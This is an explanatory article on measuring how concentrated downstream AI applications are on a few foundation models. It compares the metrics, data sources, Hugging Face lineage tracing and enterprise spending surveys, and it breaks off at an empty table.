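# How many downstream AI applications depend on a few foundation models

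## Deciding what counts as dependence and how to measure it

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data, such as a large part of the text on the web, that can be adapted to many different tasks. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, is an early example. Training a foundation model is expensive, so many companies that sell AI products rely on someone else's. A downstream application is a product or service that needs a foundation model to work, such as a customer-service chatbot or a coding assistant. If most of these applications run on a handful of models, a flaw, price rise or outage at one developer can affect many products at once. Measuring this concentration means counting the models and estimating the share of downstream applications that depend on them. No complete list of downstream applications exists, so any estimate holds only for a particular set of applications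 at a particular date.

An application can use a foundation model in two ways. It can send requests through an API, an interface to a model that someone else runs, which is how OpenAI offered GPT-3 without releasing the model itself. Alternatively, a company can download the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and run the model on machines it chooses. Models that permit this are called open-weight models, and people often modify them. They may fine-tune a model (train it further on narrower data), attach a small set of extra weights called an adapter, quantize the model (store its weights at lower precision so that it fits on cheaper hardware), or merge several models into one. The result is called a derivative, the model it came from is its base model, and the whole chain of ancestors is its lineage.

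Applications that call a model through an API depend on it differently from those that run a downloaded copy. If the API goes down, every application without a substitute stops working, while a downloaded copy keeps running whatever happens to its developer. A defect in the model's weights affects both kinds of application.

### The 2021 argument about homogenization

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) gave these models their name and discussed at length the worry about them, which it called homogenization. It described a history of increasing sharing. As machine learning spread in the 1990s, many applications came to share a learning algorithm. With deep learning, from about 2010, they also shared a network architecture, though each team still trained its own network. Applications built on a foundation model share the trained model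 itself. Two teams that run the same algorithm on different data can make quite different mistakes, but two teams that adapt the same weights start with the same mistakes.

*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) points out that a model as expensive as a foundation model pays for itself only if people use it repeatedly. This cost encourages developers to build many applications on the same few models.

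Defects in a foundation model are likely to pass to the applications built on it, because developers want adaptation to take little work and so rely on the model for most of what the finished system does. Bommasani and colleagues reasoned that the model's internal properties would therefore determine much of how that system behaves. An attacker who plants malicious examples in the training data might compromise every application built on the model, and if the model has memorized private data, any of those applications could leak it. Access through an API adds another risk. At the time, anyone who fine-tuned GPT-3 had to upload the data, however sensitive, to OpenAI's servers.

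In the abstract, every adapted model inherits the foundation model's defects, but the body often qualifies this with "might" or "could". The body also gives reasons for doubt. If a model produces toxic text, an application can filter it out. Good properties pass down too. A model that resists adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool it) can keep that resistance after adaptation, so one well-defended model could protect many small applications that would never achieve this alone. The paper compares such a model to an operating system, which is a prime target for attack but also gets far more security work than any single program that runs on it.

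The broadest factual claim in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani et al., 2021) was that almost all state-of-the-art language models of the day came from a few foundation models, such as BERT and T5. The claim was about the research field, and Bommasani et al. gave no count. They could say less about products, because companies deploy models under proprietary practices and often on private data. They also left open how far shared training data causes a model's derivatives to fail in the same ways, and called for more research. Steinhardt (2021), in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, agreed with their choice of themes but complained that they "did not carry them to their logical conclusions".

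"Homogenization" has two meanings, as a footnote in *Risks of AI Foundation Models in Education* (2021) shows. Early in the 2021 report, it means that people build with the same models and methods. Later it means that people get the same outcomes, so one person might be wrongly rejected everywhere. Counting can establish the first kind. The second, outcome homogenization, occurs when many systems fail the same people more often than chance would produce. Two applications built on one model may still differ in their prompts, data and filters, so establishing this kind requires evidence about failures, which researchers look for with experiments.

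### Choosing the unit

Counting applications comes closest to answering the question, but it gives every product equal weight. Google Search, which had 4 billion users according to the 2021 report, would count the same as a student's chatbot. A yes-or-no record of dependence would also overstate how much Google Search needed BERT, which was only one of the signals it used.

Derivatives are easier to find because Hugging Face, the main public site for open-weight models, lists them, but many aren't used in any application. Downloads are a slightly better measure of use, but software that fetches models automatically inflates the totals. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts only one download per user per day, and still calls downloads "at best proxies for real usage".

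The natural unit for API traffic is the token, a fragment of text that language models read and write. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) analysed 380 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to more than 400 models through one API, between January 2024 and April 2026. They estimate that OpenRouter handles about 2% of current world token consumption. Over that period, requests in which the model calls an outside tool grew from almost nothing to roughly half of all tokens. An application that starts making such requests can multiply its token count without becoming more dependent on its model. These requests' share of spending grew more slowly because their price per token fell, so measuring the same traffic in tokens and in dollars gives different results.

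Spending can understate how many applications depend on a model. According to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026), OpenAI's share of company spending on language models fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40% and Google's from 7% to 21%. A supplier of cheap models can support many applications but account for little of this spending, and a company that runs downloaded weights on its own machines may pay the model's developer nothing.

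### Choosing the supplier

The supplier can be defined as a model version, a family of versions, a developer or a country, and the same market can look volatile under one definition and stable under another. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* reports that in one year 66% of enterprise teams upgraded to a newer model from a vendor they already used, while 11% changed provider. Those upgrades count as changes of supplier if the supplier is a model version, but not if it is a developer.

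Small decisions about grouping also affect the count. *Ecosystem Graphs* (Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues, 2023), a map of models and the products built on them, lists the four sizes of GPT-3 as one item and credits the coding assistant Copilot to GitHub, even though Microsoft owns GitHub. When a company downloads a volunteer group's quantized copy of one of Meta's open-weight models, the credit can go to the volunteers or to Meta. Longpre and colleagues consider both choices valid, and for some analyses they credit the base model, a method known as recursive attribution.

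The best level for measuring dependence varies with the risk. A defect in the weights calls for counting the applications that use a particular model version or its descendants. Applications should be grouped by model developer for a price rise and by the developer's country for an export ban. For an outage, it may make more sense to group them by hosting company, since an open-weight model accessed through an API often runs on the servers of a company that didn't help develop it.

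Measuring dependence also requires deciding which products to include in the total. *Centralization is about Control, not Protocols (Position Paper)* (2021), a paper about the internet, describes market definition as often the most contentious part of estimating market shares, and raises the question of whether Google and Amazon compete in the same search market. Counting AI applications involves a similar question, such as whether an image generator and a legal chatbot belong in the same pool.

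### Turning shares into one number

If six of ten applications use model A, three use model B and one uses model C, the models' shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

The top-k share is the combined share of the k largest suppliers. Here the top-1 share is 60% and the top-2 share is 90%. The measure is easy to understand, but it doesn't reflect how the top k suppliers divide their combined share or how the remaining suppliers divide the rest. If eight applications used A, one used B and one used C, the top-2 share would still be 90%.

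The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) takes in every supplier by squaring each share and adding the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

In the example this is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. For the eight-one-one split it is 0.66, so the index distinguishes two splits that have the same top-2 share. Squaring gives large suppliers most of the weight. Competition authorities use percentages, so their maximum is 10,000 instead of 1, and the US Department of Justice regards a market above 1,800 (0.18 on the smaller scale) as highly concentrated. That threshold is meant for judging mergers and is not tied to the harm that a shared flaw would do.

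Small samples inflate the HHI. Ten applications that each use a different model have an HHI of 0.10, even though none of them share a model. *On the Centralization and Regionalization of the Web* (Akiwate, Habib and colleagues, 2024), which measures how websites depend on hosting companies, corrects for this by measuring how far a set of websites is from each having its own provider. Each website's distance is the number of other websites on its provider, divided by the total number of websites. If six of ten applications use model A, three use B and one uses C, the distances are 0.5 for each application on A, 0.2 for each on B and 0 for the one on C. The average is 0.36, which equals the HHI of 0.46 minus 1/10. With the paper's 10,000 websites per country, the correction is only 0.0001.

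The inverse, 1/HHI, is easier to interpret. If m suppliers have equal shares, the HHI is 1/m and its inverse is m. *XRP Network and Proposal of Flow Index* (2021) describes the inverse as a measure of the effective number of entries. Ten applications with an HHI of 0.46 have about 2.2 effective suppliers. The example has three actual suppliers, one of which supplies six of the applications, so the figure can mislead anyone who reads it as a count of suppliers.

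Neither form of the index shows which company leads. In the enterprise spending figures, the squared shares of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sum to 0.27 for 2023 and 0.28 for 2025, although the leader changed in between. The rest of the market could add at most about 0.10 in 2023 and 0.01 in 2025, depending on how many suppliers divided it. These shares alone are therefore not enough to tell whether the HHI rose or fell, even though the three companies' combined share rose from 69% to 88%.

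The Gini coefficient measures inequality among suppliers. It is 0 when all have the same share and approaches 1 when one of many has the whole market. When shares add up to 1, it equals the sum of the differences between every pair of suppliers, divided by the number of suppliers. For A, B and C that is (0.3 + 0.5 + 0.2) / 3, or 0.33. Its weakness for measuring dependence is that a market split equally between two suppliers scores 0, the same as one split equally among a thousand. It also depends on whether the list includes models that nobody in the sample uses. Adding seven of those to the example raises the Gini to 0.80, while the HHI stays at 0.46.

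### How the choices change the answer

Now suppose one developer makes both A and B. The shares by developer are then 0.9 and 0.1, and the HHI rises to 0.82 even though no application has switched models.

Weighting can also change which model ranks first. Akiwate and colleagues gave every website the same weight and suggested weighting by traffic as an extension. If the application on C has 910 users and the other nine have 10 each, C moves from last, with a tenth of the applications, to first, with 91% of the users.

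| What each share measures | Largest supplier | HHI | Effective number | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications, by model | A, 60% | 0.46 | 2.2 | 0.33 |
| Applications, by developer | Developer of A and B, 90% | 0.82 | 1.2 | 0.40 |
| Users, by model | C, 91% | 0.83 | 1.2 | 0.59 |
| Users, by developer | Developer of C, 91% | 0.84 | 1.2 | 0.41 |

The last three rows have almost the same HHI, but they differ in which company matters. A regulator concerned about the number of businesses at risk would look at the developer of A and B, while one concerned about the number of people at risk would look at C.

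Many applications use several models, a practice economists call multi-homing. In Borri and colleagues' OpenRouter data, the average account uses more than five models, and 70% of users use at least two providers. These figures probably overstate how common multi-homing is, since people who sign up for a service with hundreds of models are more likely than most to want more than one. An account is also not the same as an application. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) comes closer to measuring applications by combining OpenRouter's weekly lists of the top public apps for each model, but it misses any app that makes none of the lists.

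If two of the six applications on A also use B, counting every link gives six for A, five for B and one for C, with an HHI of 0.43. Splitting each of those two applications equally between A and B gives 0.42. Both are slightly below the earlier 0.46, which suggests that dependence has eased a little.

The second model's role determines whether dependence has eased. OpenRouter lets developers name a fallback, a model that takes over under conditions they specify. If A and B can replace each other in those two applications, an outage of A stops four applications instead of six, and an outage of B still stops three. But if the two applications need both models, perhaps because A writes an answer and B checks it, an outage of A stops six and an outage of B stops five. A list of the models each application uses would be the same in both cases.

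## Finding out which models products are built on

Companies often don't say which models their products use, so it is difficult to list the models behind each application. Researchers have identified some of them from public documents and apps' source code. Market surveys ask companies that buy AI which models they use, or record whom those companies pay.

### Maps built from public documents

Ecosystem Graphs, which Bommasani and colleagues released in March 2023, is a graph of AI datasets, models and applications, compiled by hand. An edge joins two of these assets when building one required the other. For example, Stable Diffusion, an image generator, depends on LAION-5B because its developers trained it on that dataset. Each asset has a card with details such as its licence, who may use it, roughly how many users it has and any known failures. On 16 March 2023 the graph contained 262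 assets (64 datasets, 128 models and 70 applications) and 356 dependencies.

Annotators work backwards from the product, since it is easier to find out what a product depends on than to list everything people have built on ChatGPT. Counting how many assets depend directly on each asset then shows which ones are hubs. Bommasani and colleagues highlighted four, including the ChatGPT API, which served products in many industries. They also noted that many more applications depended on OpenAI's language models than on Anthropic's, although the two companies' models performed similarly on benchmarks.

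A count of direct dependents leaves out products further down the chain. The GPT-4 API powers Microsoft 365 Copilot, which is a feature of Microsoft Word, so the count for the API includes Copilot but not Word. Stanford HAI, the university institute that announced the project, hoped the graph would show which products an outage of the OpenAI API would affect. Doing so requires following each chain of dependencies to its end, and even then the result is a minimum, because the graph contains only dependencies that have a public source.

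Bommasani and colleagues call assets "dark matter" if they must exist but the public knows almost nothing about them. Their main example is the training data for GPT-4, which OpenAI declined to describe. Products are often just as obscure. Google had not disclosed many of the models inside Google Search, and nobody could list every application that ran on ChatGPT. The cards mark a detail as "unknown" if it must exist and as "none" if an annotator looked for it and found nothing, so users of the graph can at least count the missing details.

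The 70 applications are a poor basis for estimating market shares. The team chose assets that were prominent, had unusually large effects or represented a wider class, and found them through news stories, press releases and investors' lists, a process they called "somewhat ad hoc". The field was also moving quickly, and in one week of March 2023 companies announced more than a dozen products that depended on GPT-4. The team planned to keep the graph up to date with help from volunteers, and proposed that each large developer appoint someone to maintain its entries. It is unclear whether anyone still maintains the graph, so its counts are best read as describing March 2023.

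Two members of that team, Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang, later worked on a much larger map that updates automatically, described in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026). The map links organizations instead of products. To build it, the researchers searched Google for each of 36 model providers, month by month from November 2022 to October 2026, pairing the provider's name with words such as "partnership" and "acquisition". They used a language model to extract from the resulting pages which organizations had dealings with each other, and the kind and direction of each relationship. They found about 9,700 organizations in more than 13,000 documents, and for most of the analysis kept the 4,520 that appeared at least three times.

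They also checked 50 randomly chosen relationships by hand. Of these, 45 were right in every field they checked and one had the wrong status. They couldn't check the other four, sometimes because the page had disappeared. The language model therefore seems to invent few links, but this kind of check can't measure how many links the model misses.

Google has the most supply links with other organizations (426), followed by Microsoft (331), OpenAI (311), Nvidia (275) and Anthropic (236). These links cover chips and cloud computing as well as models, and they include each company's own suppliers, so 311 isn't the number of businesses that use OpenAI's models. Across a broader set of relationships, Google still has the most links, but OpenAI ranks first on PageRank, which gives more weight to links with influential organizations, and Nvidia reaches the most organizations within two steps downstream.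 When Cen and colleagues kept only links that involve supplying models and ranked companies by how far upstream they sit, Together AI came first and Amazon second. Together AI runs open-weight models for other companies, so hosts as well as developers can rank high on this measure.

The HHI for relationships that concern models is only 0.036, the same as if about 28 of the 1,204 companies held equal shares and the rest held none. This isn't comparable to the 0.18 threshold for a highly concentrated market, because Cen and colleagues count relationships, not revenue, and their network includes buyers as well as suppliers. For example, if one company supplied 1,000 others through one link each, and every link counted once for each company it joins, the supplier would have half of the total and the HHI would be about 0.25, even though all 1,000 customers depended on it. The same data looks much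 more concentrated when measured by the share of the best-connected 10% of companies, which hold 85% of the relationships that concern models. Computing hardware has a higher HHI than models, at 0.054.

Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration across the whole network is rising, but their evidence is mixed. They cite upward trends in the Gini coefficient, the top 10% share and 1/HHI, but a rise in 1/HHI indicates falling concentration. All three can rise together if many small companies join the network while the leading ones become more equal.

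Cen and colleagues looked for chokepoints by dividing the network into communities of organizations that share many of the same contacts, then counting each organization's contacts in other communities. In the part of the network that concerns models, OpenAI has 213 such contacts, Google 177, Anthropic 168 and Meta 104. They infer that the network is sensitive to the failure of such companies. This is plausible, but the count doesn't establish it, because a customer may have a second supplier ready. Testing it would mean removing a company from the network and tracing which products stop working.

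The choice of starting points affects all of these results. Searching for 36 providers by name finds their deals first, and other companies appear mostly through those deals, so some of the providers' prominence comes from the search itself. The searches were also in English and favoured announced deals, so they probably missed many start-ups that sign up for an API with a credit card, since these are unlikely to announce it.

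### Reading an app's code

Source code can reveal a dependency that nobody has announced. In *LLMs in Mobile Apps*, Hau, Hassan and Zhou (2025) examined open-source Android apps on the code-sharing site GitHub. They searched project descriptions and discussions for 33 keywords, such as "openai", "gemini" and "claude", and found 89,170 projects. Automatic filters removed those that had no readme file, looked like tutorials or software libraries, or weren't Android apps, which left 622. The researchers checked these by hand, because keywords such as "falcon" and "palm" often had nothing to do with language models, and confirmed 132 apps. A second search, of the code in Android projects, added 17 more.

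Of the 149 apps, 111 used OpenAI's models, 41 used Google's, 7 Mistral's, 6 Meta's and 5 Anthropic's. Some apps used several vendors, so the full list adds up to 177 links between an app and a vendor. OpenAI's share is therefore 74% of apps (111 of 149) but 63% of links (111 of 177). The share of apps is the better guide to how many apps an OpenAI outage could affect. An HHI needs shares that add up to 1, so it uses the shares of links, which give about 0.45, or 2.2 effective suppliers. Because there are only 28 more links than apps, at most 28 apps (19%) used more than one vendor.

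Most of the apps were tiny. The median had 8 stars (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark), and 101 had a single contributor, yet each counts as much as AppFlowy, which had 58,129 stars. More than half were chatbots. Commercial developers may choose quite different models, and they can send requests through their own servers, which hides the model from anyone inspecting the app. Even open code shows only which vendors an app can call, not how often it calls each one. Hau and colleagues found 24 apps that used a library that can connect to several vendors.

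Nearly all the apps relied on a vendor's API, which 132 called directly or through a library. Only two ran entirely on a model stored on the phone. The study dates from February 2025, so its vendor counts may not hold for late 2026.

### Following what companies pay for

Surveys and payment records can cover commercial products whose makers disclose neither their code nor their suppliers. *2026* (2026), an annual report on enterprise AI by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, puts Anthropic's share of enterprise spending on model APIs at 55%, OpenAI's at 31% and Google's at 9%. A year earlier the shares were 40%, 27% and 21%. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed nearly 400 US decision-makers for the report in September 2026, according to the Chinese news article *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026). A second article, *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (观察者网, 2026), adds that the respondents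 control more than $4 billion of AI spending.

Menlo has a financial interest in Anthropic, the company it ranks first. It led one of Anthropic's funding rounds and took part in another worth $3.5 billion (Gülen, 2025). Menlo's spending shares are also estimates. The previous edition, *2025* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), explains that respondents reported how much of their workload ran on each model. Menlo then weighted the answers by the scale of each company's applications and compared the results with published financial figures. The spending shares in *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* match Menlo's, so they don't count as independent support.

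Another venture capital firm, a16z, put OpenAI's share of enterprise spending at about 56% in a survey that covered changes since May 2025 and expectations for 2026. That is about twice Menlo's estimate for late 2025. The two firms surveyed different companies and may define spending differently, but a gap this wide suggests that any single survey's shares are rough.

These surveys often name only the largest suppliers, but that is enough to put limits on the HHI. In mid-2025 Menlo Ventures (2025) surveyed 150 technical decision-makers and put Anthropic at 32% of usage, OpenAI at 25% and Google at 20%. Suppose the other 23% is unknown. None of the remaining suppliers can have more than 20%, or it would be in the top three. If a great many tiny suppliers divide the 23%, they add almost nothing to the index. They add the most when as few of them as possible hold it, which here means one with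 20% and one with 3%:

Lower limit: 0.32² + 0.25² + 0.20² ≈ 0.20

Upper limit: 0.32² + 0.25² + 0.20² + 0.20² + 0.03² ≈ 0.25

The same survey gives 9% to Meta's Llama and 1% to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which narrows the range to between 0.21 and 0.23.

The annual reports estimate spending instead of usage, so their figures don't continue this series. They can be compared with each other, though, and the HHI rises from 0.28 or 0.29 in late 2025 to about 0.41 in September 2026. The unnamed suppliers can't account for an increase this large, so if Menlo's shares are right, spending on model APIs became more concentrated in less than a year.

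Ramp, a business payments company, has records of what its customers buy. Its *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that 43.8% of US businesses in its data paid Anthropic in August 2026 and 39.8% paid OpenAI. Anthropic first passed OpenAI in April, by 34.4% to 32.3%, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). Ramp's panel of more than 85,000 businesses is far larger than Menlo's, but *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) points out that Ramp counts any payment during the month as adoption. A business with one chatbot subscription therefore counts as much as one whose entire product runs on the API.

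Ramp's percentages overlap, so they can't be used to calculate an HHI. In an earlier Ramp letter, *Anthropic's breakout month*, Kharazian put the share of businesses that paid both companies at 16%, twice the figure of a year before. The share must have been higher by August. Benaich reports that 55.9% of businesses paid for AI in September. If August's figure was about the same, at least 28% of businesses, or about half of those that paid for AI, paid both companies, since the two companies' shares of 43.8% and 39.8% add up to 83.6%.

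Anthropic's lead is much wider in Menlo's figures than in Ramp's, probably because a few heavy users dominate spending. Ramp attributes the vast majority of the model companies' enterprise revenue to the top 1% of firms.

Paying for a company's models is also different from building on them. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reported on an August 2026 survey about platforms for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in several steps. Of the 162 enterprises that named a primary platform, 33% chose OpenAI's, 24% Google's and 11% Anthropic's. Only 38% of those that used Anthropic's platform made it their primary one, compared with 69% for OpenAI's.

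| Source and date | Panel | What the share measures | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, September 2026 | Nearly 400 US decision-makers | Spending on model APIs | 55% | 31% | 9% |
| Ramp, August 2026 | More than 85,000 US businesses | Businesses that made any payment | 43.8% | 39.8% | Not given |
| Marshall, August 2026 | 162 enterprises | Primary agent platform | 11% | 33% | 24% |

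The agent survey's question is the most relevant to measuring what products are built on, but its sample is small and it covers only one kind of application. All three sources can miss the models inside products that companies buy. Tully and colleagues found that enterprises bought 76% of their AI applications in 2025 instead of building them, and a buyer may not know which model the seller uses. Payments can also go through an intermediary. In one entry in Cen and colleagues' data, ByteDance uses OpenAI's models through a Microsoft licence, so a record of ByteDance's payments might show only Microsoft.

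### The split between closed and open-weight models

The best recent estimate comes from the same Menlo survey, which found that open-weight models handled 19% of the tokens US enterprises used in September 2026, up from 11% a year earlier, while their share of spending fell from 6% to 4%. Their share of spending is smaller than their share of tokens because they are cheaper. 岳 reports that open models cost an average of $0.13 per million tokens and closed models about $0.70. At those prices, out of every 100 million tokens, the 19 million on open models cost $2.47 and the 81 million on closed models cost $56.70, so open models account for 4% of the bill. Closed models therefore have 81% of the market by tokens and 96% by spending, but neither figure measures the share of applications built on them.

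Ramp found that only 6.4% of businesses that pay for AI use open models. It counted customers of services that route requests to many models, and it thinks the true figure is lower because these services also offer closed models. But this method misses businesses that run downloaded weights on their own machines, so the true figure could also be higher.

The leading suppliers of open models have changed quickly. In late 2025, Chinese models made up about 10% of enterprise use of open models, according to Tully and colleagues, and Llama was the most widely adopted. By September 2026, Chinese models received 89% of enterprise spending on open models, including 61% for Moonshot AI's Kimi models alone, while Llama received 7%. The 2025 figure measures usage and the 2026 figures measure spending, but the change is too large for that to be the main explanation. Moonshot is not among the 36 providers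 that Cen and colleagues searched for, so their map may understate Moonshot's importance.

Dependencies on open models are also easier to miss. Tully and colleagues, citing press reports, write that the coding tool Cursor built its in-house model on Alibaba's open model Qwen. A customer who pays for Cursor pays nothing to Alibaba and may never see Qwen's name. A spending survey would record the payment under Cursor, and a list of Alibaba's API customers might not include Cursor. Finding the dependency requires a record of which model Cursor's developers started from.

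## Tracing fine-tunes and other derivatives on Hugging Face

Each model published on Hugging Face has its own page, called a repository, where the uploader of a derivative can name the model it came from in a tag called base_model. Researchers can use these tags to link derivatives to their base models and count how many derivatives or downloads trace back to each developer. The records exclude private models and depend on uploaders to fill in the tag.

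### Building the family trees

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped the 1.86 million models then on the site. They used Hugging Face's API to collect each model's metadata, including its tags, creation date and download count, and then fetched the model cards, in which uploaders describe their models. They linked every derivative to its base, which produced family trees of very different sizes. A merged model has at least two bases, so a family that contains one is not strictly a tree.

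One of the families descends from Granite 3.1, a language model made by IBM, and has 147 members across five generations. Developers made 18 derivatives directly from IBM's model, 5 by fine-tuning and 13 by quantizing. Only 2 of the 18, both fine-tunes, have derivatives of their own. The other 128 members descend from those two, so a count of direct derivatives would miss 88% of the family's derivatives.

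FLUX.1-dev, an image generator from Black Forest Labs, had the most direct derivatives of any model. Studies that cover only language models leave it out, which is one reason their shares differ from those for the whole site.

Before computing shares, researchers have to decide which derivatives to count. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 prominent language models released since ChatGPT. It counts a derivative only if its tag names one of these models and it has more than five downloads. It excludes copies that only convert a model to GGUF or MLX, two formats for running models on personal computers. Lambert and Brand attribute most of an odd jump in June 2024 to spam that these filters missed.

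Leaving out converted copies makes sense when measuring which models developers choose to build on, since converting a file takes little effort. There is less reason to leave them out when tracing a defect, because they probably have it too. Whether to count them matters more than it used to. In the first seven months of 2026, repositories that list the GGUF library grew by 464%, while model repositories as a whole grew by 21.5%, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a news article about Hugging Face's summer report.

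### When the tag is missing

Uploaders normally declare the base model in the header of the model card, but Laufer and colleagues found that a third of models had no card. Cards also tend to get shorter and more templated from one generation to the next, so the records are probably least complete for models many generations from the original. Because Hugging Face's metadata often lacked derivation and other details, Longpre and colleagues paid trained annotators to record them for 2,875 heavily downloaded models. Manual annotation isn't feasible for millions of models.

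Researchers can also infer lineage from the weights. Training normally starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with very different weights even if they share an architecture. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. If an untagged model's weights are much closer to those of one candidate base than to those of the others, the two models are probably related. This method fails if further training has greatly changed a derivative's weights, and it can't identify the model behind an API because outsiders can't download the weights.

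The distance between two models doesn't show which came first, because it is the same in both directions. Sclocchi and colleagues found that models with larger weights tend to be higher up in the family tree, which gives a clue about the order. Upload dates give another, except for the oldest models, because Hugging Face began recording creation dates on 2 March 2022 and gave every earlier model that date.

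### Crediting downloads to a base model

Once a family tree exists, recursive attribution can change the shares a great deal. Suppose base B has 100 downloads and its derivatives have 400, while base C has 500 downloads and no derivatives. If each download counts toward the model downloaded, B has 10% of the total, its derivatives have 40% and C has 50%. Recursive attribution credits the derivatives' downloads to B, raising its share to 50%. If four other developers made B's derivatives and had 100 downloads each, the HHI would rise from 0.30 to 0.50 with no change in what people downloaded.

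If B's weights have a defect, 50% is the better estimate of exposure, since the derivatives probably inherited it. The 10% is more useful for finding out whose files people download, for example if someone has hidden malicious code in one of them.

Some models are harder to attribute. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B by fine-tuning one of Alibaba's Qwen models on text generated by DeepSeek's own R1. By May 2026 it had 24.7 million downloads, according to Lambert and Brand. Counting by uploader assigns these downloads to DeepSeek, while recursive attribution assigns them to Alibaba. Neither method records R1's influence, and comparing weights wouldn't reveal it either, because the model contains none of R1's weights.

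Attribution can also change which country gets credit. 华尔街见闻 reports that most of the open models with more than 100 billion parameters that US organizations released in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tuned, quantized or otherwise adapted versions of Chinese models. The US chipmaker AMD uploaded many converted versions of very large models but no original model of that size. A count by uploader would list all of these as American.

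### The fall of the early leaders

Longpre and colleagues tracked 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from June 2020 to August 2025, although their introduction gives the number of downloads as 1.7 billion. Many of their results exclude downloads made more than a year after a model's creation, because old software often fetches old models automatically. For example, vLLM, a program for running language models, downloads a small model called OPT-125M during its automated tests.

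Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had between 40% and 60% of downloads. Most downloads then were of small models that classify text or turn text and images into lists of numbers for search. Then the image generator Stable Diffusion came out, and hobbyists began to publish their own adapters and variants. Within a year, image generators and similar models went from under 1% of downloads to 20%. The share of downloads from developers outside the top 20 eventually grew from 20% to more than half. Longpre and colleagues used recursive attribution for this last figure, so repackaged copies of the leaders' models can't explain the change, at least where lineage records are complete.

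They suggest that DeepSeek and Qwen may have begun a new consolidation in 2025, but the evidence is modest. The ten largest developers had 53% of downloads among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, compared with 42% in the all-time ranking. However, the all-time ranking combines developers who led in different years, so it looks less concentrated than any one year was. Even the recent ranking has an HHI of only about 0.05.

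The largest account in the recent ranking, with 16.4% of downloads, belongs to the community around LM Studio, a desktop program for running models. It mainly publishes quantized copies of other developers' models. Two more repackagers are in the top ten. Comfy, which prepares image and video models for another program, has 5.4% of downloads, and a group that converts models for Apple computers has 2.6%. Many users therefore depend on a repackager as well as the base model's developer. If a repackager makes a mistake while quantizing a model, people who use that copy get a flaw that the original doesn't have.

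### Why derivatives and tokens have different leaders

Qwen's lead is clearest in new derivatives. In Lambert and Brand's data, its share of the language-model derivatives published each month rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. The February 2026 figure may be unusually high because Alibaba released its Qwen3.5 models that month. Lambert and Brand describe Qwen's usual share since May 2025 as 40% or more. Before Qwen took the lead, it had passed from the French developer Mistral, which peaked at 57% in December 2023, to Meta, which peaked at 44% in August 2024.

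On OpenRouter, however, DeepSeek led in January 2026 with 31.1% of the tokens that open models processed, followed by the phone maker Xiaomi with 27.2%. Xiaomi's share came from MiMo-V2-Flash, which it had released the month before. OpenRouter supplied figures for only the ten most-used open models each month, which disadvantages Alibaba, whose usage is spread over many models. Longpre and colleagues chose not to use OpenRouter because they considered its users and models a limited selection, skewed towards models with no API elsewhere.

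Model size probably explains much of the difference. MiMo-V2-Flash has 309 billion parameters and DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion, so few people can afford to fine-tune them or run them at home, and paying a hosting company for access is easier. Many Qwen models are small enough to modify cheaply. DeepSeek accounts for 47% of downloads of tracked models with more than 250 billion parameters, while Qwen accounts for 44% of downloads of those with fewer than 10 billion.

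Llama shows the opposite pattern from Xiaomi's model. It still accounted for about a tenth of new derivatives in early 2026, but by August 2025 no Llama model was in OpenRouter's monthly top ten, so its recorded share of tokens had fallen to zero. Lambert and Brand write that all the available usage data correlate strongly with downloads. All their measures of adoption do show the shift from American to Chinese models, but the ranking of individual developers depends heavily on the measure.

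### Reconciling the counts for 2026

In March, Hugging Face (2026) reported more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives. Its August report, which Constellation Research quotes, counted 151,448 for Qwen, 4.7 times as many as for Llama, and 82,506 for Google. By the end of November Qwen had more than 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). The August report also said that 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives appeared each day, which fits the increase from August to November. The increase from March to August is too large for that rate, so the March report probably used data from a month or more earlier.

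Hugging Face had 2.96 million public model repositories in August, so Qwen's 151,448 derivatives were about 5% of them. This is compatible with Lambert and Brand's 69%, which covers a single month's new derivatives of selected language models. The 2.96 million include original models, image and speech models, derivatives with no declared base, and abandoned test uploads.

Fortune (2026) quotes an August statement in which Alibaba claims over 300,000 derivatives, about twice Hugging Face's figure for the same month. A broader definition could account for most of the gap. Hugging Face's count for March was 113,000, or more than 200,000 if it included every model that tags Qwen. If that ratio still held in August, the broader count would have been about 268,000. Some of the remainder may be on other sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope.

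Longpre and colleagues' figures look surprisingly low beside these. Among models created in the year to August 2025, DeepSeek had 9.6% of downloads and Qwen 4.6%, or 14% together. Downloads are counted by the account that uploaded the file, so these shares exclude copies published by LM Studio's community and others. Attributing all of that community's downloads to DeepSeek and Qwen, which is certainly an exaggeration, would raise their combined share to 31%.

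The ranking also includes image, video and search models, and it leaves out repeat downloads, which are especially common for small models. It ends before most of Qwen's growth. In Lambert and Brand's data, Qwen's cumulative downloads rose from 325 million in September 2025 to 942 million in March 2026.

| Source and period | What the figure measures | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
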